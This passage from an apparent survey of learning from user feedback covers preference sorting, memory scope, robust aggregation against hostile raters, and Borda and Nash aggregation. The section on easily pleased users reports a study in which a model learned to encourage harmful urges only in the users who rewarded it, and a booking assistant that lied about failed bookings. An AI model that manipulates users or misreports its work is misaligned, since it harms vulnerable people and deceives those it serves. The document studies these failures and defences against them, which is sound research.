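### Higher averages, with no test of who lost

Li and colleagues tested SLIFT by training two models, Qwen3-8B and Ministral3-14B, on two sources of feedback. *MemoryBench* (2025) uses a language model to simulate users and then scores the trained system on new tasks. The second source was WildFB, a dataset introduced in *WildReward* (2026) and drawn from real English and Chinese conversations. They used 15,000 of its 186,000 pieces of feedback. All scores below run from 0 to 100.

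| Test | Qwen: original → SLIFT | Ministral: original → SLIFT |
|---|---|---|
| New MemoryBench tasks | 49.2 → 55.9 | 49.8 → 53.2 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 82.6 → 86.4 | 65.9 → 69.7 |
| Wins against a reference model's answers (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 44.5 → 47.7 | 63.8 → 66.4 |
| Wins against the logged WildFB answers | 77.4 → 78.8 | 80.0 → 81.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 62.3 → 62.2 | 52.3 → 52.2 |

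The first row is for models trained on MemoryBench feedback, and the others are for models trained on WildFB. The gain on WildFB's own conversations was small, perhaps because real feedback is harder to use. Another language model judged 97% of the simulated feedback to be relevant, specific, well supported and actionable, but only 50% of the real feedback.

Teaching the Specialist when to leave an answer alone made a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained it only on APPLY examples, Qwen's instruction-following score fell from 86.4 to 72.2, below the original model's 82.6. In the full system, the Specialist made no changes on the knowledge test and changed fewer than a fifth of Ministral's answers on every other test.

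The evidence for keeping optional wishes out of the defaults is weaker. Li and colleagues compared a single adapter trained on both Fixes and Specs with one trained on Fixes alone. Adding the Specs raised Qwen's MemoryBench score by 0.4 points and lowered Ministral's by 0.4. On the instruction-following and answer-quality tests, it hurt Qwen but slightly helped Ministral. The complete system, which adds a second adapter, beat both versions, so the second adapter is useful. But these averages don't show that turning preferences into defaults generally makes models worse.

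The tests also don't show whether anyone was harmed, because none of them tracks individual users, compares people who made a correction with people who didn't, or reports how many answers got worse. A direct test would train on corrections from one set of users, then compare the old and new models for people who had never made those corrections, using measures such as the share of answers that got worse.

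### Learning from edits

Users often correct a model by rewriting its text without explaining why. Someone who edits a summary may fix a date and cut two adjectives in the same edit. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* compares ways to learn from such edits. The model can learn to imitate the edited text, to prefer it to the original, or to reduce the amount of editing users do.

Imitation works well only if people edit thoroughly. The paper's bound on the error of imitation includes a term of order $(1-\gamma)D$, which doesn't shrink with more data. Here $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that a user turns a response into the ideal one, and $D$ is the distance between the original model's responses and the ideal model's. If people usually stop editing halfway, the model learns to produce half-corrected responses. Learning from preferences avoids this problem, because even a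 partly edited response is better than the original, but it needs data that cover enough of the possible responses.

Misra, Pacchiano and their co-authors tested this with a language model acting as the user. In one version, the simulated user edited each response to meet every preference in a hidden set, and in the other it edited for only a few of those preferences, chosen at random. The researchers then measured how much editing the trained model's summaries still needed, relative to the summaries' length.

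| Training method for summaries | Trained on thorough edits | Trained on partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Prefer the edited text to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Train several models, choose during use | 0.28 | 0.44 |

For emails, learning from preferences beat imitation in both versions, and it also beat combining the two when the edits were partial. No single method was best in every setting. The last row of the table describes a system that tries the trained models on new requests and increasingly uses whichever one's output needs the least editing. In its worst of the four settings, this system trailed the best method by 0.159, about the same as combined training at 0.161. The largest gaps for imitation alone and preferences alone were 0.58 and 0.87.

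A developer can also postpone the decision about scope by keeping several versions instead of merging everything, then using each person's edits to choose a version for them during use. However, the paper doesn't test disagreement between users. Its theory assumes a single ideal way of responding, and its simulated preferences depend on the type of document, not on who is editing. The method can learn from one person's edits or from everyone's, so the developer sets the scope by choosing the dataset. If an edit both corrects a date and changes the style, it would still need to be split, as SLIFT splits messages, before the date correction alone could go to everyone.

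### Where to store a correction

Once a developer has judged the scope of a correction, there are three main places to put it.

| Place | Whom it affects | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Everyone | What every valid answer needs | One person's taste becomes the default |
| Conditional adapter | Anyone whose request shows the right cues | Options that depend on the task | The request may not reveal what this user wants |
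| A user's memory | That user | Personal tastes and needs | The assistant uses it where it is irrelevant |

A user's memory is usually a store of text that the assistant searches for relevant entries. The text is easy to inspect, and deleting an entry is much simpler than removing information from trained weights. A later section covers the alternative of giving each user a small adapter. The drawback of private memory is that nobody else benefits from what one user has taught the assistant.

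*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system meant to avoid that problem by storing procedures in a shared memory and each user's preferences in a private one. A shared entry can explain how to order a drink and remind the assistant to check the customer's preferred temperature, but the temperature itself stays private. In web-browsing tests with four models, sharing procedures raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over private memory alone. The gain depended on whether users already had experience of the website. With Qwen, it fell from 4.1 points when none did to slightly below zero when nearly all did.

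The researchers also let assistants retrieve other people's preferences, each labelled with its owner, and told them to treat these only as weak hints. On a set of coding tasks where each user had their own rules, all four models scored lower than with ShareMem. Gemma, an open model from Google, scored 50.1 out of 100, compared with 57.6 for ShareMem and 56.9 when it had only the user's own preferences. Access to other users' rules therefore hurt Gemma's score more than the shared procedures helped it.

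An audit of the failures found assistants following the wrong person's preferences despite labels showing whose preference was whose. One user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the assistant ordered it hot, as another user had, and attributed the choice to the first user's own history. Hu and colleagues confirmed such errors in 3.4% of the failed coding tasks, and in 10.7% of Gemma's. The share was similar for failed service tasks, such as food orders and travel bookings. They used a language model to screen the failures and didn't measure how many cases it missed, so the true rates may be higher. The results are direct evidence that one user's preference can make a model worse for another even when the preference is only labeled text in a prompt, and trained weights don't carry such labels.

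Even when a user's preferences affect only that user's answers, the assistant still has to decide when to apply them. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up personal details unnecessarily or use them to flatter the user. Assistants with memory scored 26% to 61% lower than the same models without it, and more elaborate memory systems tended to do worse. A remembered preference can dominate an answer, support it or play no part, which are the three options in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026). *PairPref* (2026) points out that a preference may not apply even when it matches the topic of a request. A vegan who asks for a history of cheese-making, for example, presumably wants to read about cheese despite their diet.

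### The model sorts its own corrections

All of this depends on sorting corrections accurately, and SLIFT uses the same model it is meant to improve to do the sorting. Li and colleagues checked the results by having a stronger language model reclassify 500 components from each category. For WildFB, its labels matched 84.4% of the Fix labels. Of the other 78 components labeled Fix, it classified 44 as optional, 22 as Null and 12 as uncertain.

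We can use these figures to estimate both kinds of mistake. Of every 1,000 WildFB components, Qwen labelled about 194 as Fixes. About 17 of those would be optional wishes that enter everyone's defaults. About 60 real requirements would be labelled Spec or Null, so the Generalist would never learn them. SLIFT therefore seems to miss more than a quarter of the corrections that it should apply to everyone. Its mistakes would mostly leave the defaults unchanged, which is probably safer for other users.

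This assumes that the second model was right. The two models may share blind spots, which is where user feedback is most valuable. Don-Yehiya and colleagues introduced errors into good answers, then asked a model to improve them with and without a user's feedback. In cases where only the version with feedback fixed the error, a stronger model asked to choose the better version picked the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. With feedback from real conversations the figure was 34%, although in that test the automatic check of whether a problem had been solved agreed poorly with human reviewers. These models were comparing answers, not sorting feedback, but a model that can't recognise a repaired mistake may dismiss the correction as optional. A model may also accept a false correction as a Fix. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models trained on written critiques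 can learn to follow wrong ones.

Even with better sorting, some users will need a change that is only a preference for most people. Suppose a blind user asks for a train timetable and then explains that their screen reader garbles tables. A table is a valid answer to the request, so the test classifies the correction as a Spec. That is the right result for the shared defaults, since most people want timetables as tables. But this user can't read the answer without the change, and the Specialist won't make it next time unless the new request mentions a screen reader, so the user has to explain again.

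The label "optional" therefore means only that the model can leave something out for other people. SLIFT also needs to check whether the person who asked for each Spec will need it again. If so, the Spec belongs in that person's memory, with a note of when it applies.

People can also disagree about what counts as a valid answer. A model trained mostly on American text might classify a change from day-first to month-first dates as a Fix, which would then be applied to everyone. A second model with similar training would probably classify it the same way. Asking people from different countries and professions to classify a sample of the same corrections would reveal some of these cases. Where they disagree about what a valid answer requires, the developer has good reason to keep the correction out of the shared weights.

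## Handling mistaken and hostile feedback

A correction can have the right scope and still be wrong. If a user tells the assistant that antibiotics cure flu, the claim applies to answers for all users, so a developer who believed it would train the model to tell everyone. Ratings are harder to check because they usually come without a reason. People may approve of a failed answer because they want to be polite, can't see that it failed, were flattered by it, or want to damage the model.

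### Thanks for failed attempts

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied how such errors affect models over time. In 127 runs of up to a year, small language models attempted tasks by day, mostly in a simulated online shop, and simulated users reacted to each attempt. Every night, the model's LoRA adapter was trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the shop model's test score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

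Kongsilp then used a second small model as the judge and showed it the user's request and reaction but not the result. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had trained on one to three failed attempts that ended with the user warmly thanking the model for trying and leaving. Models that collapsed this way almost entirely stopped buying things.

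An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of cases where the user gave up or complained politely as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59% instead of 70%). After two weeks, four of the five new runs scored between 53 and 60, and the fifth had collapsed after one bad lesson. By day 60 the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when the judge was given the outcomes. Kongsilp hasn't established whether the shortage of lessons caused the decline.

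Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help when users don't know what happened. In τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer can't see the database in which the assistant changes bookings, and 80% of the accepted lessons came from failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It still fell to 13% when the judge knew the true outcomes, so false lessons explain at most part of the decline.

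Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Kongsilp points out that this is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a judge that read reactions, the model learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven runs ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other thirteen ended below 28, and the model in that run never learned from anything.

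Kongsilp simulated single users and merged nothing, so any conclusion about shared models is an inference. Pooling many users would dilute the effect of one who politely gives up, but not of a mistake that most users share. On τ²-bench the mistakes did look shared. Before any training, the judge found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones.

### Users who are easily pleased

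A model can also learn to give harmful advice only to the users who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful urge. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage that 2% and continued to give everyone else sound advice. It distinguished the two groups by cues in each user's background, even when the background didn't describe the user as gullible.

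Harm to 2% of users would barely change an overall average. Measuring each user's change separately wouldn't reveal the harm either if the measure is the user's own rating, because these users would be counted as better off. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two defences. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in one setting, a booking assistant that had learned to lie about failed bookings learned to talk users out of booking instead.

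The experiment used a small model and simulated users, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A less targeted form of the problem appeared in the April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes most attempts to train manipulation out of models as having mixed success or needing cumbersome evaluations.

### Limiting one person's influence

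*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's ratings can change a model for everyone. Many defences therefore limit how far any one person can move the result. In the ten-user example, suppose again that nine users want 0, and that the tenth is either an attacker who reports 1,000 or an honest user who wants 10.

| Merging rule | Attacker reports 1,000 | Honest user wants 10 |
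|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 1 |
| Mean, with reports capped at 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |

The cap and the median both stop the attacker, but they treat the honest user in exactly the same way. That user's loss is 81 under the plain mean, 90.25 under the cap and 100 under the median, and the median's result is no better than the old model's.

Real updates contain many numbers, so the cap applies to the length of the whole update. This is called clipping:

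$$\text{clip}(\Delta_k) = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

where $\lVert \Delta_k \rVert$ is the length of user $k$'s update and $S$ is the longest the developer allows. An update twice as long as $S$ shrinks by half but keeps its direction. The median works on each parameter separately.

A cap on the number of examples per user, like Ouyang and colleagues' limit of 200 prompts, stops people from gaining influence by submitting large numbers of examples. None of these limits is enough against someone with many accounts. If ten fake users report 5 and nine honest users report 0, the mean is about 2.6 and the median is 5.

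Differential privacy combines clipping with random noise and gives an exact guarantee. Let $Q$ be a set of users, $Q'$ the same set without one of them, and $M$ the training procedure. For every set $\mathcal{G}$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(Q) \in \mathcal{G}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(Q') \in \mathcal{G}] + \delta$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger protection. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta$ is negligible. If the model would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning to recommend a certain scam without the attacker, the attacker can raise that to at most about 1.65 in 1,000. But the same bound applies to a nurse who is the only user to type the name of a rare drug. If the model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning the name without the nurse, it has at most a 1.65 in 1,000 chance with the nurse's data. This is an exact form of the conflict that Yu and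 colleagues described between limiting outliers and learning from them. A larger $\varepsilon$ gives both people more influence.

Models that learn continually have a further problem, because an attacker can watch how the model changes and adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculated upper limits on the harm such an attacker can do when the model estimates a mean or is a simple classifier. The defences they studied were noise and regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero. In their simplest example, each new data point $z_t$ changes the estimate $\theta_t$ to

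$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \eta - \eta\sigma)\,\theta_t + \eta z_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the strength of the pull. In the long run, the estimate averages the mean of the incoming data divided by $1+\sigma$. If a tenth of the data are an attacker's fives and the rest are honest zeros, it averages 0.5 without the pull and 0.25 with $\sigma = 1$. But if everyone is honest and wants 2, the same pull leaves the model at 1. Bose and colleagues give the developer a single formula for choosing such settings, which adds the model's normal loss to a weighted bound on the damage from an attack.

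Similar limits are only now appearing in preference training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed preferences. It notes that earlier work on training from fixed sets of preferences dealt mostly with random errors, not deliberate ones.

### What the limits cost when everyone is honest

Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured the drawbacks of these defences on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Even when every participant was honest, the median and similar rules reduced the influence of whichever one sent the most unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital group for heart disease, in Switzerland with 30 training patients, and the largest centre for skin photographs. The median roughly halved the influence of each.

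On the skin photographs, the median lowered accuracy, averaged over the types of lesion, from 49.6% to 44.3%. Accuracy stayed at 49.4% with a form of clipping that limits each update's distance from a running centre. Clipping only shortens an unusual update, whereas the median can ignore it. The median was also the defence under which more than half of Yu and colleagues' Reddit users had local models that were better than the shared one.

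Weighting the median by the amount of data let one skin centre determine the result alone, because it held 53.4% of the training images. (In the ten-user example, a tenth user with more than half of the examples would likewise set the merged value to 10.) Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 74.3% with a weighted mean but 43.1% with the weighted median. When Malkani made the dominant centre hostile, the attack lowered accuracy by another 25 points.

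Malkani also separated the damage done by a hospital's attack from the damage done by losing its honest data. When the largest skin centre attacked, the unweighted median lost 7.5 points because the centre's honest data were missing and only 3.8 because of the attack. A developer who looked only at the total loss would underestimate how well the defence had worked.

The median can also let harmful updates through. In one test on the heart data, the attacker kept every parameter one standard deviation from the honest average. The worst-served honest hospital lost 9.5 points under the median but almost nothing under the plain mean. *Fairis* (2026) explains that rules like the median are vulnerable because they assume harmful updates are outliers, and an attacker can avoid being one. Malkani's models were simple and the groups small, so the size of these effects may not carry over to millions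 of users.

### Telling unusual users from hostile ones

If an honest user and an attacker both send the number 10, no rule based only on that number can distinguish them. The developer needs other information, such as each user's past behaviour.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues compared judging single labels with judging whole users. Their simulated users each marked about ten messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with users' labels in the rest.

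Looking at several labels from each user helps because honest users sometimes disagree with the model too. Suppose an honest user disagrees 20% of the time and a troll 70% of the time. Removing every label that disagrees would throw away a fifth of the honest labels. Rejecting only users who disagree on at least five of ten labels would catch 95% of the trolls and remove 3% of the honest users. But this test could not distinguish a troll from an honest user whose unusual standards lead them to disagree 70% of the time.

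| Error rate of the trained classifier | All users honest | Half are trolls | Half mark subtle unsafe messages as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove all troll data, using the true answers | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The filters did little harm when everyone was honest. They made results worse in the last column, where the trolls sent only unsafe messages without obvious bad language and marked them all as safe. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that judging each user as a whole also improved detection in conversations from a deployed chatbot. However, a user with a poor record may simply disagree with the majority. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that schemes for rewarding contributors may punish honest clients who don't conform.

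Another clue is whether the model should have found the user's data easy. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *FedPCA* that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have high losses, and that the two groups' losses can overlap completely. They therefore add a score that doesn't use the labels and measures how clearly the model's internal features separate a client's images into groups. When a client's loss is high, blurred groups mean the data are probably rare and the model needs to learn from them, while clear groups mean the labels are probably wrong.

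This could protect the nurse whose vocabulary the model hasn't learned. It probably wouldn't protect someone who uses familiar labels differently for a good reason, since the model would separate that person's examples clearly but still predict different labels.

A small set of trusted examples can help too. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied merging rules, covered in a later section, that enlarge the updates of badly served users. Under such a rule, a large update may come from an honest user with a high loss or from an attacker who inflated it. A filter based on size rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the honest users with the highest losses.

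Their method, also called FUSE, gives the server 20 trusted examples of each class. The server works out how each class would change the model, then checks whether a user's update could be a mixture of those changes. The method rejected at most 9.7% of the same honest submissions on average, and 86% to 99.8% of the hostile ones. In its worst case, an attack on a classifier of news articles, it rejected 68% of the high-loss honest submissions and none of the hostile ones. The method assumes that honest users have different mixtures of the same kinds of examples, so an honest user with a new kind of example may still look hostile. An attacker can also send an update that looks like a plausible mixture. One such attack reduced accuracy on photographs from 82.4% to 65.6%, and Sun and colleagues concede that their two tests cannot identify such an update as malicious.

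### Checking facts without counting votes

For questions of fact, the developer can check the claim instead of judging the user. Suppose nine users say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the tenth says Canberra. Following the majority keeps the error, and a filter may mark the tenth user as a troll. Looking up the answer gives the right result however many users are wrong. A developer can also run a proposed code fix against tests, or check the booking database to confirm a booking after a customer says thanks. Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist.

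Checking also has limits. Tests for code can miss bugs, and a reference source can be out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that training models to be truthful requires developers to define truth, and can accidentally reward deception that is harder to detect.

A preference, such as wanting short emails, can't be checked against facts. If one user's preference is very different from everyone else's, the developer can store it in that user's memory or adapter instead of deciding whether the person is sincere. An attacker who sends false preferences then mostly harms their own assistant. But this doesn't protect people who reward a model for encouraging their worst impulses. Williams and colleagues expect separate models for each user to make that problem worse, because each model could adapt more closely to one person's weaknesses.

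## Turning conflicting preferences into one training signal

A developer can store each user's tastes in a separate memory, but the shared model still needs a default answer for users it has no information about. Developers usually set that default by training on ratings from many users. When those users want different things, the training method determines whose preferences the default satisfies.

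Few developers choose a rule for this deliberately. It comes with the reward model's loss function, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model. That model gives the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

Each response has one score $r$, the same for everybody. Halpern and colleagues explain that when people really disagree, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda score, the average rate at which a response beats the others. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed this score as a voting rule in the 18th century. The link between the fitted scores and Borda score is much older than language models, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) restated it for preference training.

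### The compromise wins

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and users compare each pair equally often. Sixty percent of users rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B has the highest score, although 60% of users prefer A to B. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last.

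The proof is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For every response $y$, this means that

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) \;=\; \text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)$$

where $z$ runs over all the candidates and a response ties with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda score. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts, which goes up whenever $r(y)$ goes up. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score.

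In the example, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The model then predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B and that 78% prefer A to C. The true figure is 60% in both cases. The two predictions do average 60%, which is all that the condition above guarantees.

Reinforcement learning can turn a small gap in scores into a large difference in behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{s\,r(y)}$, where a larger $s$ means a weaker penalty. If the three responses start out equally likely, the model gives B 51% of the time when $s = 1$ and 95% of the time when $s = 10$.

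Many developers replace a split among annotators with the majority's choice before they train the reward model, and this can reverse the outcome. A wins both of its contests by majority, so this step makes A the top response.

The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every response. Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same parameters, so raising one score can change others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model can then rank one response below another even though every annotator preferred the first.

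### Candidates that nobody needs

Without C, A wins by 60% to 40%. Nobody prefers C to B, yet including C changes whether A or B becomes the default. This is only partly a defect, because the comparisons with C show that 40% of users put A last. However, C is in the data only because the model happened to generate it, and a different set of candidates could have produced the opposite default from the same users.

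Near-duplicates have a similar effect, and language models produce a lot of them. Suppose the model writes four paraphrases of A instead of one, and people choose between the paraphrases at random. Each version of A then has a Borda score of 0.54, while B's score falls from 0.7 to 0.52, so A becomes the default even though no user has changed their mind.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard method is vulnerable to near-duplicates and proposes giving less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. If the four paraphrases shared the weight of one response, B would win again. In an experiment with neural networks, near-duplicates affected the standard scores significantly more than the weighted ones. But the developer still has to define what makes two responses close. A crude measure of similarity would count two refund policies as near-duplicates even if they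 differed only by the word "not".

### What comparisons can't show

The Borda winner might still be a good compromise. Checking this requires knowing how satisfied people would be with each response, but comparisons show only which of two responses someone chose.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction this can cost. They assume that user $i$ would get some utility $u_i(y)$, between 0 and 1, from response $y$, and prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_i(y) - u_i(y')))$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what they like more. When $\beta$ is about 4.6, someone comparing a response worth 1 to them with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The distortion of a training method is

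$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any permitted model could give}}{\text{average utility that the trained model gives}}$$

for the population of users on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users could get only half the satisfaction that was possible.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user provides one comparison. Suppose 19% of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from any other, while the remaining 81% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The special response then has an average utility of 0.19, and each of the others has 0.08. But with $\beta = 4.6$, every pair of responses splits the votes almost exactly 50–50, so a developer can't tell from the data which response is special and has to guess. If there are many candidates, the guess will nearly always be wrong, and users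 will get less than half the average utility they could have had.

The information disappears because the curve $\sigma$ flattens. The 19% care ten times as much as the majority, but their votes are only about 4.3 times as far from an even split. The users who lose are a minority with a strong need, like the blind user in an earlier section whose screen reader garbles tables.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

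$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is roughly $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. The table gives their bounds for $\beta = 4.6$. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method with a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization gives the same result as RLHF in their analysis, so it has the same bounds.

| Method | Model free to change | Model held close to the original |
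|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and Direct Preference Optimization | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | 2.34 | 2.34 |

A simplified version of their construction shows why RLHF can do so badly when the model has to stay close to the original. Suppose 95% of users get a utility of 1 from response Z, 0.22 from X and 0 from Y. The other 5% get 1 from Y and 0 from X or Z. The original model almost never gives Z, and the limit on change keeps Z rare, so the choice is between X, with an average utility of 0.21, and Y, with 0.05.

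If nearly all the training comparisons involve Z, the reward model mostly learns how X and Y do against Z. Y wins 5.9% of its comparisons with Z, because a few users strongly prefer it, and X wins 5.1%. RLHF therefore trains the model to give Y, although X would win about 70% of direct comparisons with Y. The distortion has no upper limit if the developer can choose which responses to pair, instead of drawing the two independently.

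These bounds are worst cases, and they don't measure how any existing chatbot treats its users. The proofs consider a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, and they assume that everyone has the same $\beta$ and that a utility of 0.5 means the same thing for each person. The bounds also concern average utility, so a method can have low distortion and still leave some users with zero utility.

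Slightly richer data would help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each annotator can be enough, under some conditions, to work out what types of user there are and how common each type is. Developers can't do this if they discard the record of which ratings came from the same user. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Three remedies on one example

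Researchers have mainly tried to improve on a single averaged reward in three ways. Nash learning from human feedback uses head-to-head win rates instead of scores. Max-min training maximizes the reward of whichever group would be worst off. Per-user reward models let a response's score depend on who is asking.

The example with A, B and C shows how much the choice matters. Suppose everyone gets a satisfaction of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last. The table leaves out the penalty for changing the model.

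| Method | Answer | The 60% | The 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Always B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Nash learning | Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Max-min training | A a third of the time, otherwise B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Per-user rewards | A for the 60%, B for the 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nash learning has the best guarantee, but here it gives a lower average than the single reward model and leaves 40% of users with the answer they like least. Its guarantee limits how low the average can fall in the worst population, but doesn't ensure a higher average in every population. The perfect result for per-user rewards depends on the table's assumption that the developer knows which group each user belongs to.

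### A contest between two models

In Nash learning, two models compete to write the response that people prefer. Training aims for an equilibrium, a model that no permitted opponent would beat more than half the time. In practice, the model trains against versions of itself. In the example, A beats both of the other responses, so the equilibrium always gives A.

The guarantee follows from this definition. One permitted opponent is the model that would give users the highest average utility, $U^*$. The trained model, with average utility $U$, wins at least half of its comparisons with that opponent. Gölz and colleagues enclose the curve $\sigma$ between straight lines and show that this is possible only if

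$$L\,U - \ell\,U^* \ge 0, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\beta) - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\beta}$$

so the ratio $U^*/U$ is at most $L/\ell$. For $\beta = 4.6$ that is $0.25/0.107$, or about 2.34. The proof for RLHF has to apply the straight-line bound twice, which is why its limit is the square of this number.

Nash learning can also represent disagreements that no set of scores can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. This happens if a third of users rank them 1-2-3, a third 2-3-1 and a third 3-1-2, even though each user's ranking is consistent. To fit these figures, the first response's score would have to exceed the second's by $\log 2$, the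 second's the third's by the same amount, and the third's the first's, which is impossible. Nash learning gives each response a third of the time.

Dong and colleagues show that a more capable reward model doesn't always handle disagreement better. They divide a reward model's avoidable error into two parts, one from treating different responses as the same and one from circular preferences, which no scores can fit. A more detailed representation of the responses reduces the first part but can increase the second, because it reveals more circular preferences. On data about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

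The original guarantee for Nash learning covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended it to many overlapping groups at once, such as people over 60 and people who write in Welsh. Their method gives one model the user's group memberships as input and trains it so that, within each group, no fixed way of answering would be much more popular than the model's answers. Given enough data, the same limit of 2.34 then applies to every group.

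The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Its distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. This means the best single recipe for that group would have satisfied its members 8% more than the new method did, and 28% more than Nash learning did.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than the experiment suggests. Suppose there are four responses and ten groups, and the smallest group contains 5% of users. After 100,000 comparisons, the formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that no rival answer would win that group's comparisons by more than 72 percentage points. After ten million, the limit falls to about 7 points. A developer also has to name the groups in advance, so the guarantee doesn't protect a minority that nobody thought to include.

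### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, don't need to know the groups in advance. Their method first sorts users into a chosen number of groups. It alternates between estimating which group each user belongs to and fitting a separate reward model $r_g$ to each group $g$. It then trains a single language model $\pi$ to achieve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_g(x, y)\big]$$

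with the usual penalty for drifting from the original. At every stage, the training works to raise the score of whichever group is currently doing worst.

A single reward model provably serves a group less well than it could have been served. The minimum shortfall is proportional to $\epsilon(1 - \eta)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $\eta$ is the group's share of the population. Small groups with unusual preferences therefore have the largest guaranteed shortfall.

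They demonstrated the problem with GPT-2, an early language model, writing film reviews. Most simulated users wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length. The rest wanted short reviews, positive or not. After training with a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. Averaging the preferences made the minority's count for too little, even though a short positive review would have pleased everyone.

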